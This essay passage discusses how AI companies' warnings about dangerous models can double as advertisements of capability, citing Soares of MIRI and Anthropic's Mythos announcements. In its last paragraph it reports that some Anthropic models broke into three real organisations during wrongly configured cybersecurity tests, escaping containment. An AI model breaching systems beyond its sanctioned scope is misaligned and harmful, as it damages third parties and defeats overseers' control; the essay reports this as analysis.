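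Soares, writing for MIRI, thinks people also judge sincerity by tone. He argues that timid communication about AI's dangers, especially in Washington, "smells fishy" and has probably done harm. A company raises the same suspicion when it says its product might be catastrophic in the same cheerful voice it uses to announce a new feature.

A company's sincerity matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to trust it, but does little to reduce the attention hazard. An investor who hears that a model can break into every major browser learns something about the model's value whatever the company's motive. A sincere warning may even be the better advertisement. If a company gives up a billion dollars in sales because it fears its own model, rivals have good reason to believe that the model is powerful. A reader who dismisses a warning as marketing may discount the danger and still think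 the company is far ahead.

The kind of danger a company describes may matter more than its reason for describing it. Anthropic's announcement in April was mostly about what other people could do with Mythos, and a rival could read it without concluding that such a model was dangerous to own. In July, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had broken into three real organisations because Anthropic had set up its own tests wrongly. A rival who reads that disclosure also learns how capable the models are, but learns too that Anthropic had failed to contain them.
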